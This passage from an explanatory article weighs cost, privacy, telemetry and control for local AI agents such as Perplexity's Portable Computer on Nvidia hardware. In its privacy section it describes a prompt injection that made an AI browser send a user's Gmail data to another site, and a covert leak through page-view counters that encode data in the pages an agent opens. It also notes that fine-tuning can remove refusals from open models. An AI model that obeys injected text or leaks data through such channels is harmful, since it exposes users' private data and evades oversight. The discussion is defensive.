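Local work also costs a little in electricity. If the whole machine draws 200 watts and a task takes half an hour, the task uses 0.1 kilowatt-hours, which costs about 2 cents at US prices. This hardly changes the result. But at half an hour each, 7,200 tasks would keep the machine busy day and night for 150 days.

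The lower success rate matters far more. The next table deducts 2 cents for electricity from the saving per task in every row except the first.

| How the customer works | Saving per task | Tasks to recover $4,699 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything local, with free electricity | $0.65 | 7,200 |
| Everything local | $0.63 | 7,500 |
| Local first, with failures run again in the cloud at $0.65 | $0.37 | 12,800 |
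| Local, with a cloud adviser | $0.215 | 21,900 |

The first two rows make the local model look better than it is, because they count a failed task as a saving. The third assumes that the customer spots every failure at no cost. On Terminal Bench, the local model failed 23 more tasks per hundred than Opus. If each of those failures takes five minutes to find and deal with, and the customer's time is worth $30 an hour, the extra failures cost about $57. That is nearly all of the $65 saved on the cloud bill for the same hundred tasks.

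Portable Computer also requires a paid Perplexity subscription, which is an added cost for anyone who doesn't already subscribe and would otherwise pay a model provider directly. Suppose the subscription costs $20 a month, or $240 a year. A customer who runs ten tasks on each of 250 working days saves $1,575 a year on cloud models at $0.63 per task, or $1,335 after paying for the subscription. Even if every local task succeeds, the customer needs about three and a half years to recover the price of the machine, or more than 60 years at two tasks a day.

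A DGX Spark from ASUS cost $5,999 in November, which would raise the simple figure from 7,200 tasks to about 9,200. The $0.65 estimate covers one set of command-line tasks, and long research jobs may cost more. At $2 per task, the simple figure would fall from 7,200 to about 2,350. Cloud prices may also fall over the years it takes to complete that many tasks.

Someone who already owns a gaming PC with a 24 GB card has no new machine to pay for, so even a few local tasks a week save a little money. A translator who bought a DGX Spark just for her tax folder would probably lose money on it. Her reason to buy one would be privacy, which the calculation above doesn't include.

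### Whose permission the app asks for

When Portable Computer asks for permission to use the cloud, the user decides. The translator is the right person to ask about her own bank statements. At an accounting firm, however, the statements belong to clients, and the firm may have promised to keep them on its own machines. If an employee clicks "allow", the employee has approved the use of the cloud without the firm being consulted.

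For administrative control, a firm would need to set the rule in advance, prevent employees from overriding it, and record what each machine sent out. Consent of this kind doesn't meet those requirements, which matters because Perplexity has offered Portable Computer to business subscribers since launch.

Perplexity's closest answer, Hybrid Compute, came a week after the launch. Nuñez reported that administrators can set one sensitivity policy for the whole organization and review a full record of what leaves each device. That covers two of the firm's three needs, but it isn't clear that it covers the third. According to Android Authority, when Hybrid Compute detects private information, it normally lets the user choose what to do, including uploading everything to the cloud anyway. Unless the company policy removes that option, an employee can still send out a client's statements, and the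 administrator will find out only from the record.

These controls are also for Hybrid Compute on Macs. Accounts of Portable Computer describe only the permission request, so a firm that wants to use it on Windows or Linux should ask Perplexity whether administrators can turn off escalation.

The sandbox on Macs has the same weakness. Staff said that if the agent tries something it shouldn't, the sandbox stops it and asks the user for permission. Perplexity doesn't currently let anyone turn these checks off altogether, but he wouldn't be surprised if it someday let certain people do so.

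OpenShell could give the firm a stricter rule if the whole app ran inside it. An administrator would write a policy that omits every cloud model's address, so an employee's click would have no effect. But this works only if employees can't edit the policy or approve new addresses. Delgado describes OpenShell's policies as "user-defined", and on an office computer the user usually isn't the administrator.

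## What running locally keeps private, and what it does not

Privacy here means limits on who can obtain someone's data. An accounting firm protects its clients' privacy by keeping their statements on its own machines. Security is protection against theft, damage and break-ins, and control is the power to decide what an agent does. Delgado's title describes access as both "private" and "secure", but people can have privacy without security, as when an agent accidentally deletes files that nobody else has seen. They can also have control without privacy. If the translator chooses to send her bank statements to a cloud provider, one more company has them, even if it guards them perfectly.

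### Why a provider can't misuse what it never received

The privacy argument for local AI goes like this:

1. The model and the harness run on the user's machine.
2. Prompts and files therefore don't have to go to a model provider.
3. A provider that never receives them can't keep them, train on them, leak them or hand them to a court.

The conclusion is almost true by definition. How much it matters depends on how likely those things are. A lawsuit against OpenAI gives one documented case.

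The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023, alleging that the company had trained its models on the newspaper's articles without proper payment. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep all its chat logs so that the newspaper could look for evidence, according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*. The order covered chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erases within 30 days. *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, by OpenAI's chief operating officer (Lightcap, 2025), says the customers affected included everyone on ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and businesses that connected their own software to OpenAI's models without a contract against retention.

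The court issued the order because even short-lived data can become important evidence once a lawsuit begins, according to *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, a summary by the law firm Duane Morris. OpenAI soon asked the court to reconsider, but the court refused for the time being because it was too early to decide whether the order was proportionate. In October the two sides agreed to wind the order down, and Judge Ona Wang approved the change on October 9. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended as of September 26, but it still had to keep some of the logs it had already set aside. On October 22, Lightcap wrote that OpenAI was holding a limited amount of data from April to September 2025, that only a small legal and security team could open it, and that the newspaper would not receive it "at this time".

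The order required OpenAI to preserve data, which is milder than requiring it to hand the data over, and the description of how safely the data was stored comes from OpenAI. Still, a dispute that users had no part in led the company to keep chats they had deleted. If the translator had used a local model, OpenAI would have had no copy to keep. A court can also order her to preserve or hand over files on her laptop, but that order comes to her, and she can hire a lawyer and object.

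When an agent runs locally, data doesn't have to leave the machine, but it may leave anyway if the agent searches the web or uses other companies' services. Those abilities are part of what makes agents useful.

### What leaves the machine in five tasks

The table assumes that Portable Computer works as Perplexity describes. It leaves out usage reports to the software's makers.

| Task | What leaves the machine | Who receives it |
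|---|---|---|
| Reviewing tax forms with the network off | Nothing | Nobody |
| Analyzing a spreadsheet and posting the result to Slack | The finished analysis | Slack and the members of the channel; possibly Perplexity |
| Searching the web | Search terms, the addresses of pages the agent opens, and the machine's internet address | Perplexity and the websites |
| Sending one step to a cloud model | The question and any context the harness includes | The company that runs the model, and probably Perplexity |
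| Reading a document that contains a prompt injection | Possibly anything the agent can read | The attacker, through any site the agent can reach |

In Perplexity's demonstration with tax forms, the credit counter stayed at zero, but this is weak evidence of privacy because the counter measures only billable cloud work. An app could send out usage data or whole files without charging for it. Turning off the network is a better test. If the agent still finishes, the model is running on the machine and no data left the machine during the job, although the app could save a report and send it later.

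In another demonstration that Nuñez described, the agent analyzed a startup's user data locally and posted the analysis to a Slack channel. The raw spreadsheet could stay on the machine, but a summary can unintentionally reveal private details. For example, if a table shows average spending by town and the company has only one customer in Leeds, the Leeds average is that customer's spending. It isn't clear whether Perplexity also gets a copy of what the agent posts. According to the Perplexity Computer entry in Slack's app directory, the company stores data indefinitely, though deletion is possible. Portable Computer may connect to Slack differently.

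The Windows app also has connectors for Outlook, OneDrive, Google Drive and Gmail, according to Geekzone. Files from those services are already on Microsoft's or Google's computers. If a client emails an invoice to the translator's Gmail address, Google already has a copy when her agent reads it, so using a local model only avoids giving the invoice to another company.

A web search sends out far less text, but the agent chooses the search terms. To identify an unfamiliar payment, it might search for a client's name together with an amount from the bank statement. Android Authority reports that the agent always asks before it searches the web. That helps only if the user sees the search terms before agreeing.

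How Perplexity uses a search depends on the user's subscription. For Pro and Max users, a setting that allows training on their data is on by default, according to Perplexity's help page on data collection. They can turn it off, but the company can't remove training data it has already collected. It never trains on Enterprise customers' data. The page doesn't mention Portable Computer, but the same rules probably apply to searches that reach Perplexity's servers.

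A company that receives a user's data may also share it with others. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Machine Accused of Sharing Data With Meta, Google* (2026) describes a proposed class action over trackers on Perplexity's website, which allegedly gave Meta and Google full access to users' conversations. The accusation is unproven and concerns the website, not Portable Computer. Perplexity says on its help page that it doesn't sell data and shares it only with service providers or when the law requires it.

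Cloud escalation is harder to judge because "one step" could mean a little text or a lot. The question "Can a translator who rents her flat deduct a home office?" is about 15 tokens and reveals little. If the harness attaches everything it has read so far, the same request also includes 50,000 tokens of statements and receipts. Tom's Guide reports that the app sends the individual step and that files can remain on the device. That description fits both cases, because the app could send text copied from a file without sending the file itself. The translator would need to see the outgoing text to know what she was approving.

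A prompt injection can leak private data even when no cloud model is used. The programmer Simon Willison describes a demonstration in which text on a web page led Fellou, an AI web browser, to open the user's Gmail account and send private data to another site. A local model would not have prevented the leak, because the data left through the browser's own access to email and the web.

OpenShell's network rules would limit such an attack, but data can still leak through an approved site. *OpenShell*, a page of notes on a personal website, summarizes an October discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News in which one commenter gave page-view counters as an example. Suppose an attacker has 27 pages on an approved site, each with a public counter. By opening some pages and skipping others, the agent could encode an eight-digit account number in binary, using only ordinary page requests.

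Another commenter proposed a rule that is easier to apply, which is that no single agent should have untrusted text, private data and network access at the same time. The translator's agent has all three as soon as it reads a stranger's invoice with the web switched on. She could instead give the tax folder to an agent with no network access, and look up the deduction rules with a second agent that can't see the folder. She would have to copy the answers between them herself, because agents that pass text to each other can also pass on an injection.

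### What the software reports to its makers

Telemetry is the usage data that software sends back to its developer. It usually leaves out the user's files, but it can show which features someone uses, when and how much.

Portable Computer requires a subscription, so Perplexity has the translator's email address and payment details before her agent opens a file. Perplexity also collects search queries and usage data, according to its help page. It is unclear whether the app reports details of local tasks, such as how many she ran or which tools they used.

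Accounts differ on whether OpenShell sends telemetry. NVIDIA's *Which AI coding agent sandbox keeps all execution logs* (March 2026) says that it sends none to outside services. But *OpenShell* reports that people in the October discussion quoted the line "OpenShell collects anonymous telemetry" and noted that it was on by default. Nvidia may well have added telemetry between March and October, since the software changed a great deal in that time, but the October account is second-hand. Users can turn telemetry off with an environment variable, a setting that a program reads when it starts. If OpenShell comes inside Perplexity's app, Perplexity will presumably choose the setting.

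DGX Spark owners raised a similar complaint on Nvidia's forum, in the thread *DGX Dashboard sending usage data to NVidia by default*. The dashboard showed data sharing as switched on, even for people who had declined it during setup. Someone replying on Nvidia's behalf called this a display bug and said the machine sends nothing unless the owner agrees during setup. That may be right, but owners couldn't confirm it by looking at the switch.

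Nvidia's *Telemetry and Privacy* gives a better idea of what such reports contain, although it covers the NeMo developer tools and not OpenShell. The main NeMo program sends command names, running times, token counts and the type of processor, under a random identifier that changes every 30 days. Nvidia says none of the tools send prompts, model outputs or file contents. Reports like these might show a company that somebody processed a large amount of text on a Sunday evening, but not what the text was about.

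Even software with statistics turned off may contact its maker. According to OpenClaw, its always-on assistant leaves feature statistics off by default, but a daily update check sends the program's version, the operating system and the processor type. The operating system also sends reports. Coastal Carolina University's *Computers*, a privacy guide that is openly hostile to Windows, says consumer versions of Windows 11 send some "required" data that users can't turn off. This applies to anyone who runs Portable Computer's Windows app, regardless of what Perplexity and Nvidia collect.

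Crash reports are a greater privacy concern than usage statistics because some include a copy of part of the program's memory. An agent's memory may hold the bank statement it was reading when it crashed. Neither Perplexity's help page nor Nvidia's NeMo page mentions crash reports, so a cautious user may want to look for a setting that turns them off. A firewall program can show which addresses the machine contacts and how much data it sends, though encryption usually hides the contents.

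Data is difficult to get back once it has been sent. NVIDIA's privacy policy gives people the right to see, correct and erase their personal data (NVIDIA, 2025). But with anonymous telemetry, the company would first have to identify which records belong to the person asking, and a well-designed system makes that impossible.

### Thieves, backups and other users

Cloud providers employ people to guard their servers, whereas laptop owners have to secure their own machines. If someone steals the translator's laptop, disk encryption keeps the tax folder unreadable without her password, but it helps much less if the thief takes the laptop while she is logged in.

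Malware that runs under her account can usually read whatever she can. OpenShell does not prevent this, because it confines the agent and the malware runs outside the sandbox. OpenShell can also have flaws. OSV's *CVE-2026-65091* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes one in versions up to 0.0.33. It involves the gateway, the program that manages sandboxes. A malicious gateway could run unauthorized commands and so expose information. The translator would be at risk mainly if she connected to somebody else's gateway, and newer versions were out well before the entry appeared in August.

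Agents also create new private data. According to NVIDIA's *Observability*, OpenShell logs every network connection and every decision about file access. Nvidia's March page adds that each connection record includes the destination and the program that made the request. This log is useful after something has gone wrong, but it also lists the websites that the agent visited on the translator's behalf, perhaps including a page about tax debts or a medical deduction.

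Some harnesses keep notes on the work. UC San Diego offers its staff and students agent software that saves daily summaries on the user's computer, and users can choose to sync these notes to OneDrive. Backup and syncing programs can easily copy private files off the computer without the user noticing. If the translator keeps her tax folder in OneDrive, Microsoft receives her bank statements even though no cloud model ran. Older copies may remain in the backup after she deletes the originals.

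Other people with access to the computer may be a bigger privacy concern than any company. Family members who share an account can open the agent's past conversations, and an office administrator can usually read an employee's files. If colleagues share a DGX Spark, its administrator may be able to read all their prompts. A well-run cloud service may expose data to fewer people than an old, unencrypted laptop in a shared house, though the company running the service can read it.

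### Cloud services that keep or see less

A zero-retention contract forbids the provider from storing prompts and answers. The provider's computers still process the text but don't log it. The OpenAI case is good evidence that these contracts work. Lightcap explained that the preservation order didn't affect customers who had them, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. Those customers got much of the privacy expected from local AI, with access to a stronger model than a laptop can run.

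A promise not to train on data protects less, since the provider can still keep the data. Perplexity, for example, doesn't train on Enterprise customers' files but keeps uploads for seven days. It also has zero-retention agreements for Enterprise data with model providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Organizations with at least 50 Enterprise Pro seats, or one Enterprise Max seat, can set their own retention period and force deletion. The help page describes these protections only for Enterprise plans, so they may not apply to a translator with a Pro subscription.

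A contract's main weakness is that the customer can't easily check whether the provider keeps to it. The text is also readable on the provider's servers during processing, so an intruder or a dishonest employee with enough access could copy it.

Confidential computing addresses this problem with hardware. The processor sets aside a protected area, called an enclave, whose contents the server's operator can't read. Before the user's device sends any text, it checks what software the enclave is running. The processor computes a fingerprint of that software and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. If they match, the device and the enclave agree on an encryption key, and the text stays encrypted until it is inside the enclave. The enclave encrypts the answer before sending it back.

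Saad-Falcon and Narayan's group developed Minions, a system that shares work between local and cloud models. They report that the group built a version that runs the cloud part this way on Nvidia's H100 data center chips, and that even administrators with full rights on the cloud machine can't read the text. This is the developers' own summary, but it shows that the method can work with large models.

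The user still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the software inside the enclave. That software could save every prompt to an outside server, so somebody has to examine it before accepting its fingerprint. The operator can also see when requests arrive and roughly how long they are. Unlike a contract, the enclave protects the user even if the operator secretly replaces the software, perhaps under a court order, because the fingerprint would change and the user's device would refuse to connect.

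Running the model locally is the translator's best option if she already has a suitable machine. She has little power to negotiate a contract and no staff to examine enclave software, and a small model can sort her receipts. She can also turn off the network during the job, which gives her stronger assurance than any provider's promise.

The accounting firm has a harder choice because its more difficult work may need a large model, and managing security on dozens of laptops is a burden. Perplexity's Jon Staff admitted that a fully cloud-based system with the best models will almost always produce better output, according to Engadget's *Perplexity's Hybrid Compute splits sensitive tasks between cloud and local AI*. A zero-retention contract is probably the better choice for most of the difficult work, if the firm's clients allow it. But if the firm has promised that statements will never leave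 its own machines, neither a contract with a provider nor an enclave in someone else's data center can satisfy that promise.

Confidential computing suits an organization, such as a law firm with a case against a cloud company, that needs a large model but can't accept the risk of the operator reading its data. The organization needs technical staff, or an outside auditor it trusts, to check the software.

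A large organization can also run models on its own servers. UC San Diego does this for its agent software, and it neither stores prompts nor trains models on them. No outside model provider receives the text, and the models can be too large for a laptop. But an employee who wants to keep something from the employer is better off using a machine at home.

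## Who controls an agent that runs on the user's machine

An accounting firm can keep every client's statements on its own laptops and still depend on other companies for the software that runs there. The control that Delgado promises is mainly a choice of model. An agent's owner may also care whether the model will still be available next year, who decides what the agent may do, and whether anyone can stop criminals from using the same software. Different people hold these powers, which can conflict, because a model that nobody can take away from the translator is also one that nobody can take away from a thief.

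### Choosing and changing the model

Users who own their laptop can run any open-weight model that fits in its memory and whose licence allows their use. Perplexity chooses which models Portable Computer offers, though users can connect their own. Employees have less say over a work laptop, because their employer usually decides which programs they may install.

She can also change the model by fine-tuning it. Delgado links to guides for several tools, including LLaMA Factory, Unsloth and Nvidia's NeMo. Suppose she has 500 expenses from earlier years, each with the category her accountant gave it. For each expense, the software measures the probability the model gives to the accountant's category, then adjusts the model's weights slightly to raise that probability. After a few passes through the list, the model should sort new expenses more like her accountant does.

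Adjusting every weight in a model takes far more memory than running it. In a common setup, the training software keeps about 16 bytes per parameter for the weight itself, the latest adjustment and running averages of earlier ones. For a 27-billion-parameter model, that is about 432 GB, more than the combined memory of three DGX Sparks.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. A model's weights form large tables of numbers. A table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns has 25 million of them. LoRA adds the product of two thin tables:

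new weights = original weights + (5,000 × 16 table) × (16 × 5,000 table)

The thin tables together hold 160,000 numbers, or 0.6% of the original. Only these numbers need 16 bytes each, and the original weights can stay in 4-bit form, so a 128 GB machine has plenty of room.

The result is a file the translator can keep and copy. A cloud company that fine-tunes a model for her receives her examples and usually keeps the tuned model on its servers. Still, fine-tuning may not be worth the trouble for one tax folder. A page of sorting rules in the request might work nearly as well, and training on a narrow task can make a model worse at others. A firm with thousands of sorted expenses has more to gain, and Delgado's claim about fine-tuning refers to companies.

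### Replacing Windows with Linux

RTX Spark laptops come with Windows 11, which is still the recommended system for them, according to Rudra. An owner who doesn't want Microsoft to control the operating system can now try Ubuntu or Omarchy.

Canonical's list of laptops for Ubuntu has the ASUS ProArt P14 and P16, the Dell XPS 16 Creator Edition, the HP OmniBook X 14 and OmniBook Ultra 16, the Lenovo Pro 9n and Yoga 9n 2-in-1, and the MSI Prestige N16 Flip AI+. Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra, which had the lowest pre-order price, isn't on it, and neither are the compact desktops. Omarchy supports fewer machines, but Delgado promises support for more manufacturers "shortly".

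An owner who wants to switch from Windows to Ubuntu has to start in Windows. The owner first installs firmware updates through Windows Update (on ASUS laptops, also through the MyASUS app) and turns off device encryption, then writes the Ubuntu image to a USB drive and installs Ubuntu beside Windows. Canonical advises people to keep Windows, back up their data and have the manufacturer's recovery tools ready. Turning off encryption leaves the bank statements on a laptop less protected, so the translator should find out beforehand whether she can turn it back on afterward.

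Sneddon lists two known problems with the Ubuntu image. Suspend is unreliable, so the laptop may not sleep or wake properly. The system also reserves half the memory for the graphics processor, which leaves 16 GB for everything else on a 32 GB laptop until the owner runs a script to change the split. NVIDIA has not said when the experimental phase will end.

In *putting linux on my rtx spark laptop*, Pfeiffer (2026) describes installing Arch Linux on an ASUS ProArt P16 three days after the laptops went on sale, although ASUS officially supported only Windows. Pfeiffer started from Nvidia's work for Ubuntu, another version of Linux, then corrected the tables that describe the laptop's hardware to the operating system, patched the keyboard driver and added a separate driver for sound.

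Linux ran well on the laptop. A file-compression test was about as fast as on Windows. The main processor and the graphics processor could both use all 116 GiB of usable memory, whereas Windows reserves some regions for only one of them. On another reviewer's Windows version of the same laptop, the graphics processor could use 109.7 GiB, about 6 GiB less. Pfeiffer cared more about not having to move a slider and restart to change how memory was split. A quantized Qwen model and its context cache took up nearly 90 GiB.

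This shows that an owner can replace the operating system without permission from Microsoft or ASUS. But Pfeiffer maintains packages for Arch Linux and can write the missing parts, which few buyers can do. The finished system still used Nvidia's graphics driver and ASUS's speaker firmware.

### Keeping the model available

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) discusses this alongside an executive order from the same month. The order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. It disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the article argues that the government has created a licensing system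 in practice. OpenAI, for example, limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The government could do this quickly, with one order to one company, because Anthropic's customers use the models on servers that Anthropic controls or rents. A customer whose agent depended on either model had to switch to another model or wait, and an agent that works well with one model may need new instructions and tests with a different one.

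A downloaded model is a file on the owner's disk. A government could order websites to stop offering it, or even ban its use, but it can't switch off the copies that people already have. Inkling 2 Mini takes up about 20 GB, so the translator could keep a spare copy on a cheap USB drive. The rest of the agent is less secure:

| Part | Who can withdraw or change it | What the owner still has |
|---|---|---|
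| Cloud model | The provider, or a government through the provider | Nothing |
| Downloaded weights | Nobody from a distance | The complete model |
| Portable Computer | Perplexity | The user's files; the app probably stops working when the subscription ends |
| Graphics driver | Nvidia, which decides what later versions support | The installed version |
| Windows | Microsoft, through updates | The installed version, without security fixes once support ends |

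If Perplexity ended Portable Computer, the translator could run a model like Qwen 3.8 in an open source harness such as Pi. She would have to set up the harness herself and would lose Perplexity's skills and connectors, but she would keep the model, which is an advantage over a cloud agent.

The graphics driver is harder to replace. It passes the model's calculations to the graphics processor, and without it the model runs on the main processor, usually much more slowly. Pfeiffer's installer keeps the Linux kernel and the Nvidia driver at fixed versions while ordinary programs update, because a mismatched update could stop the laptop from working. The fixed versions miss security fixes, however, and a model that comes out next year may need a newer driver. Borja (2026) reports in *Windows is getting the open-source Nvidia GPU driver* that an open source alternative for Linux will get a Windows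 version for desktop and gaming use. It won't replace the official drivers soon.

Nvidia also decides how fast some of its cards can run. TechSpot's *Modders unlock hidden AI power* describes a limit on how fast GeForce gaming cards multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the results at higher precision. Owners of three older generations had faster hardware than they could use until modders removed the limit, which nearly doubled some benchmark results. For the translator, the limit would matter mainly in fine-tuning and in reading long documents.

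Governments can also restrict hardware. Export controls can stop a company from selling AI chips to customers in another country, so someone there may have the weights but no good machine to run them on. Machines also break. A laptop that needs three weeks of repairs is unavailable for longer than Anthropic's models were in June, while a cloud provider can move its customers to another server within minutes. Local models protect the translator against a company's or a government's decision, but she has to prepare for ordinary failures herself.

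### Deciding what the agent may do

A person who works alone owns the laptop, writes the rules and bears the consequences, but in an office these roles fall to different people. In its press release on agents, NVIDIA promises organizations "greater control". A firm that can forbid its staff to send statements to the cloud takes some control away from them.

ServiceNow's Arc runs on an employee's computer and relies on OpenShell to enforce policy there. Delgado doesn't say who writes that policy. ServiceNow sells to businesses, so the employer most likely writes it, perhaps starting from one that ServiceNow supplies.

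How much Arc's routing tool, NeMo Switchyard, saves depends on how well the cheaper model copes. Suppose the small model costs a tenth as much per request, and 80 of every 100 requests go to it:

80 × 0.1 + 20 × 1 = 28

The firm then pays 28% of what the large model alone would cost. If the large model has to redo a quarter of the small model's answers, the firm pays for another 20 large requests, and the figure rises to 48%. These numbers are illustrative, since Delgado gives none for Switchyard.

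Delgado says routing lets "users" direct their requests, and he describes it as a way to reduce cost, not to protect privacy. He doesn't say where each model runs. If the small model is on the laptop and the large one is in a data center, every request passed to the large model sends text off the machine. In Portable Computer, the user has to approve this. Delgado doesn't mention an approval step in Arc, so a firm would have to find out whether its policy can block the large model for some kinds of work.

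An employer's rule has clear advantages over a series of pop-ups. It applies in the same way to every employee, even a tired one, and to jobs that run at night. The firm can also show it to a client. But its author has to predict what people will need. If the rule blocks a tax authority's new website in the week before a deadline, staff may paste the statements into a public chatbot on their own phones, where no rule applies.

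ServiceNow describes containment as graduated, with the response depending on the risk, the agent's permissions and the business process it supports (Anthony, 2026, *ServiceNow ties agent containment to business context*). An agent that starts reading unusual files might, for instance, lose its network access but keep working on a payroll that is due that day. Stopping it completely would better protect the files but could delay people's pay. Weighing those two harms takes knowledge of the whole process, which an employee who sees only one permission request usually lacks.

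Employers can set rules for agents without buying one like Arc. *Solo.io Pushes Agentic AI Governance to the Desktop with Open-Source agentdesktop* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) describes a free tool that covers agents staff may already use, such as Claude Code and Codex. The tool lets a company set policies for the agents, manage their identities, and see what they are doing. Seeing the agents' activity helps after an incident, but it takes away some of the employees' privacy.

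Some companies use a second model to classify an agent's behavior and decide whether to allow it. Nvidia's press release names CrowdStrike and Cisco among the security companies that run such models on its hardware. The second model can handle cases that a fixed rule doesn't cover, such as an email that reveals too much. It can also make mistakes, and a prompt injection that misleads the agent might also mislead the second model. A network rule is more reliable for blocking an address that the agent must never contact.

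The software maker keeps some power in each case. Perplexity and ServiceNow decide which settings their customers see, and an update can change the defaults. Nvidia has less power over OpenShell than a vendor normally has over its product because anyone may copy and change the code, though this freedom matters mainly to companies with programmers.

### Misuse that nobody can see

A cloud provider can refuse a request, notice that a customer is asking for help with break-ins, and close the account, but nobody can do this with a downloaded model. The privacy that keeps the translator's statements from a provider also hides a criminal's work, and the developer can't recall the weights if they turn out to be more dangerous than expected.

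Most developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but this is a weak barrier when the weights are open. The same fine-tuning methods that teach a model to sort expenses can also teach it to stop refusing, and with LoRA this takes little compute. OpenShell protects users from their own agents, but it doesn't stop an attacker, who can run the agent without it.

Attackers do use open models. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. So closing a model doesn't entirely prevent criminals from using it, though a provider can cut off the stolen accounts it finds. The agency also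 said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. It didn't say what share used open models, so we can't tell how many would have failed without them.

Developers can remove dangerous material before training, as the Chinese company Moonshot did with material on cyberattacks for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model scored 33%, so the removal reduced the new model's gain by only about a sixth, from 57.5 points to 48. A model that is good at programming in general can probably work out much of what the missing texts contained.

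Moonshot then made the weights public on November 4 (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). Anyone can now train the missing material back in, although they would have to collect it and pay for the training. Restoring the material is harder than removing a refusal, because the attacker has to add knowledge that the model lacks.

Defenders of open models argue that outsiders can inspect them. A researcher can test a downloaded model for as long as necessary, look at its internal calculations and publish the results without the developer's consent. A company's security staff can use it to search their private code for flaws. These are real benefits, but inspection finds only what people think to look for, and a developer can't correct copies already downloaded.

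They also argue that open models increase competition and independence. Companies that host the same open model have to compete on price. The withdrawal in June shows that independence has a practical benefit. A hospital abroad that used one of the two Anthropic models lost access to it because of a decision in Washington. A hospital with downloaded weights would have kept its model, but so would a criminal group.

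The disagreement is mostly about how much an open model adds to what attackers could do without it. If it mainly makes familiar attacks easier, better security practice is the right response, and the benefits to everyone else probably outweigh the harm. The British agency's findings support this view for the autumn of 2026. But open models improve quickly, as the rise from 33% to 81% shows. Someone who expects a coming model to make new kinds of attack possible has good reason to want a check before the weights are released, because a release can't be undone.

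Model size offers some protection against abuse for now. Most users of the largest open models rent them from a hosting company, which can watch for abuse much as OpenAI or Anthropic can. No one can supervise the models that fit on a laptop, but they are also weaker.

### What Nvidia gains, and what runs on other hardware

Nvidia has a financial interest in nearly every part of this arrangement. It sells the chips in the machines, and it gives away OpenShell and the Nemotron models, which make those machines more useful. It has also invested in Perplexity, and around the launch of Portable Computer it was reportedly discussing a further investment that would value Perplexity at more than $30 billion. Because the two companies are business partners, Perplexity's choice of Nvidia's hardware and sandbox is not an independent endorsement.

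Running agents locally can also require more chips for the same amount of work. If the translator's agent runs for half an hour a day, her graphics processor is busy 2% of the time. In a data center, the same chip could serve other customers the rest of the time. Nvidia earns money from both, so it doesn't need local AI to replace the cloud.

Nvidia's message about ownership also came at a convenient time. Martindale (2026), in *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*, connects the company's phrase "own your own intelligence" with US action against chip smuggling to China and the fall in the price of renting cloud graphics processors in Asia that followed. The timing doesn't prove a motive, since Nvidia had been selling the DGX Spark for more than a year. Its commercial interest gives it a reason to say more about cloud companies' control over customers than about its own, though that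 doesn't make the privacy argument wrong.

A buyer can test Nvidia's talk of control by checking what would still work on another company's machine:

| Part | Works without an Nvidia chip? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Mini | Yes, on AMD cards and Apple computers | RigBase; TrustList |
| Muse Spark Open | Yes, on two large Mac Studios | Meta |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | Yes, with enough fast memory | Sneddon |
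| OpenShell | Yes, on Linux, and on Macs through a virtual machine | NVIDIA |
| Portable Computer for Windows and Linux | No | Tom's Hardware |
| Clusters made with NVIDIA Sync | No | Delgado |

The models are the most portable part. Even Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt comes as a 22 GB package for Ubuntu that doesn't need an Nvidia graphics processor. Perplexity's app is the least portable, and its separate Mac version uses other models.

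Small technical choices can also make users dependent on Nvidia. Many AI programs use CUDA, Nvidia's system for running calculations on its graphics processors, and CUDA programs don't run directly on AMD or Apple chips. Delgado links to a guide for compressing models into NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, which runs fastest on recent Nvidia hardware. Pfeiffer's Qwen model was Nvidia's 4-bit version and ran with CUDA software. Somebody who set up an office this way could still move to AMD or Apple machines, but would have to download the model in another format, replace the server program and test the agent again. Fine-tuning examples are easier to move because they are plain text, which works with any model. A firm that spends months correcting its agent's mistakes should therefore save the corrections as well as the weights trained on them.
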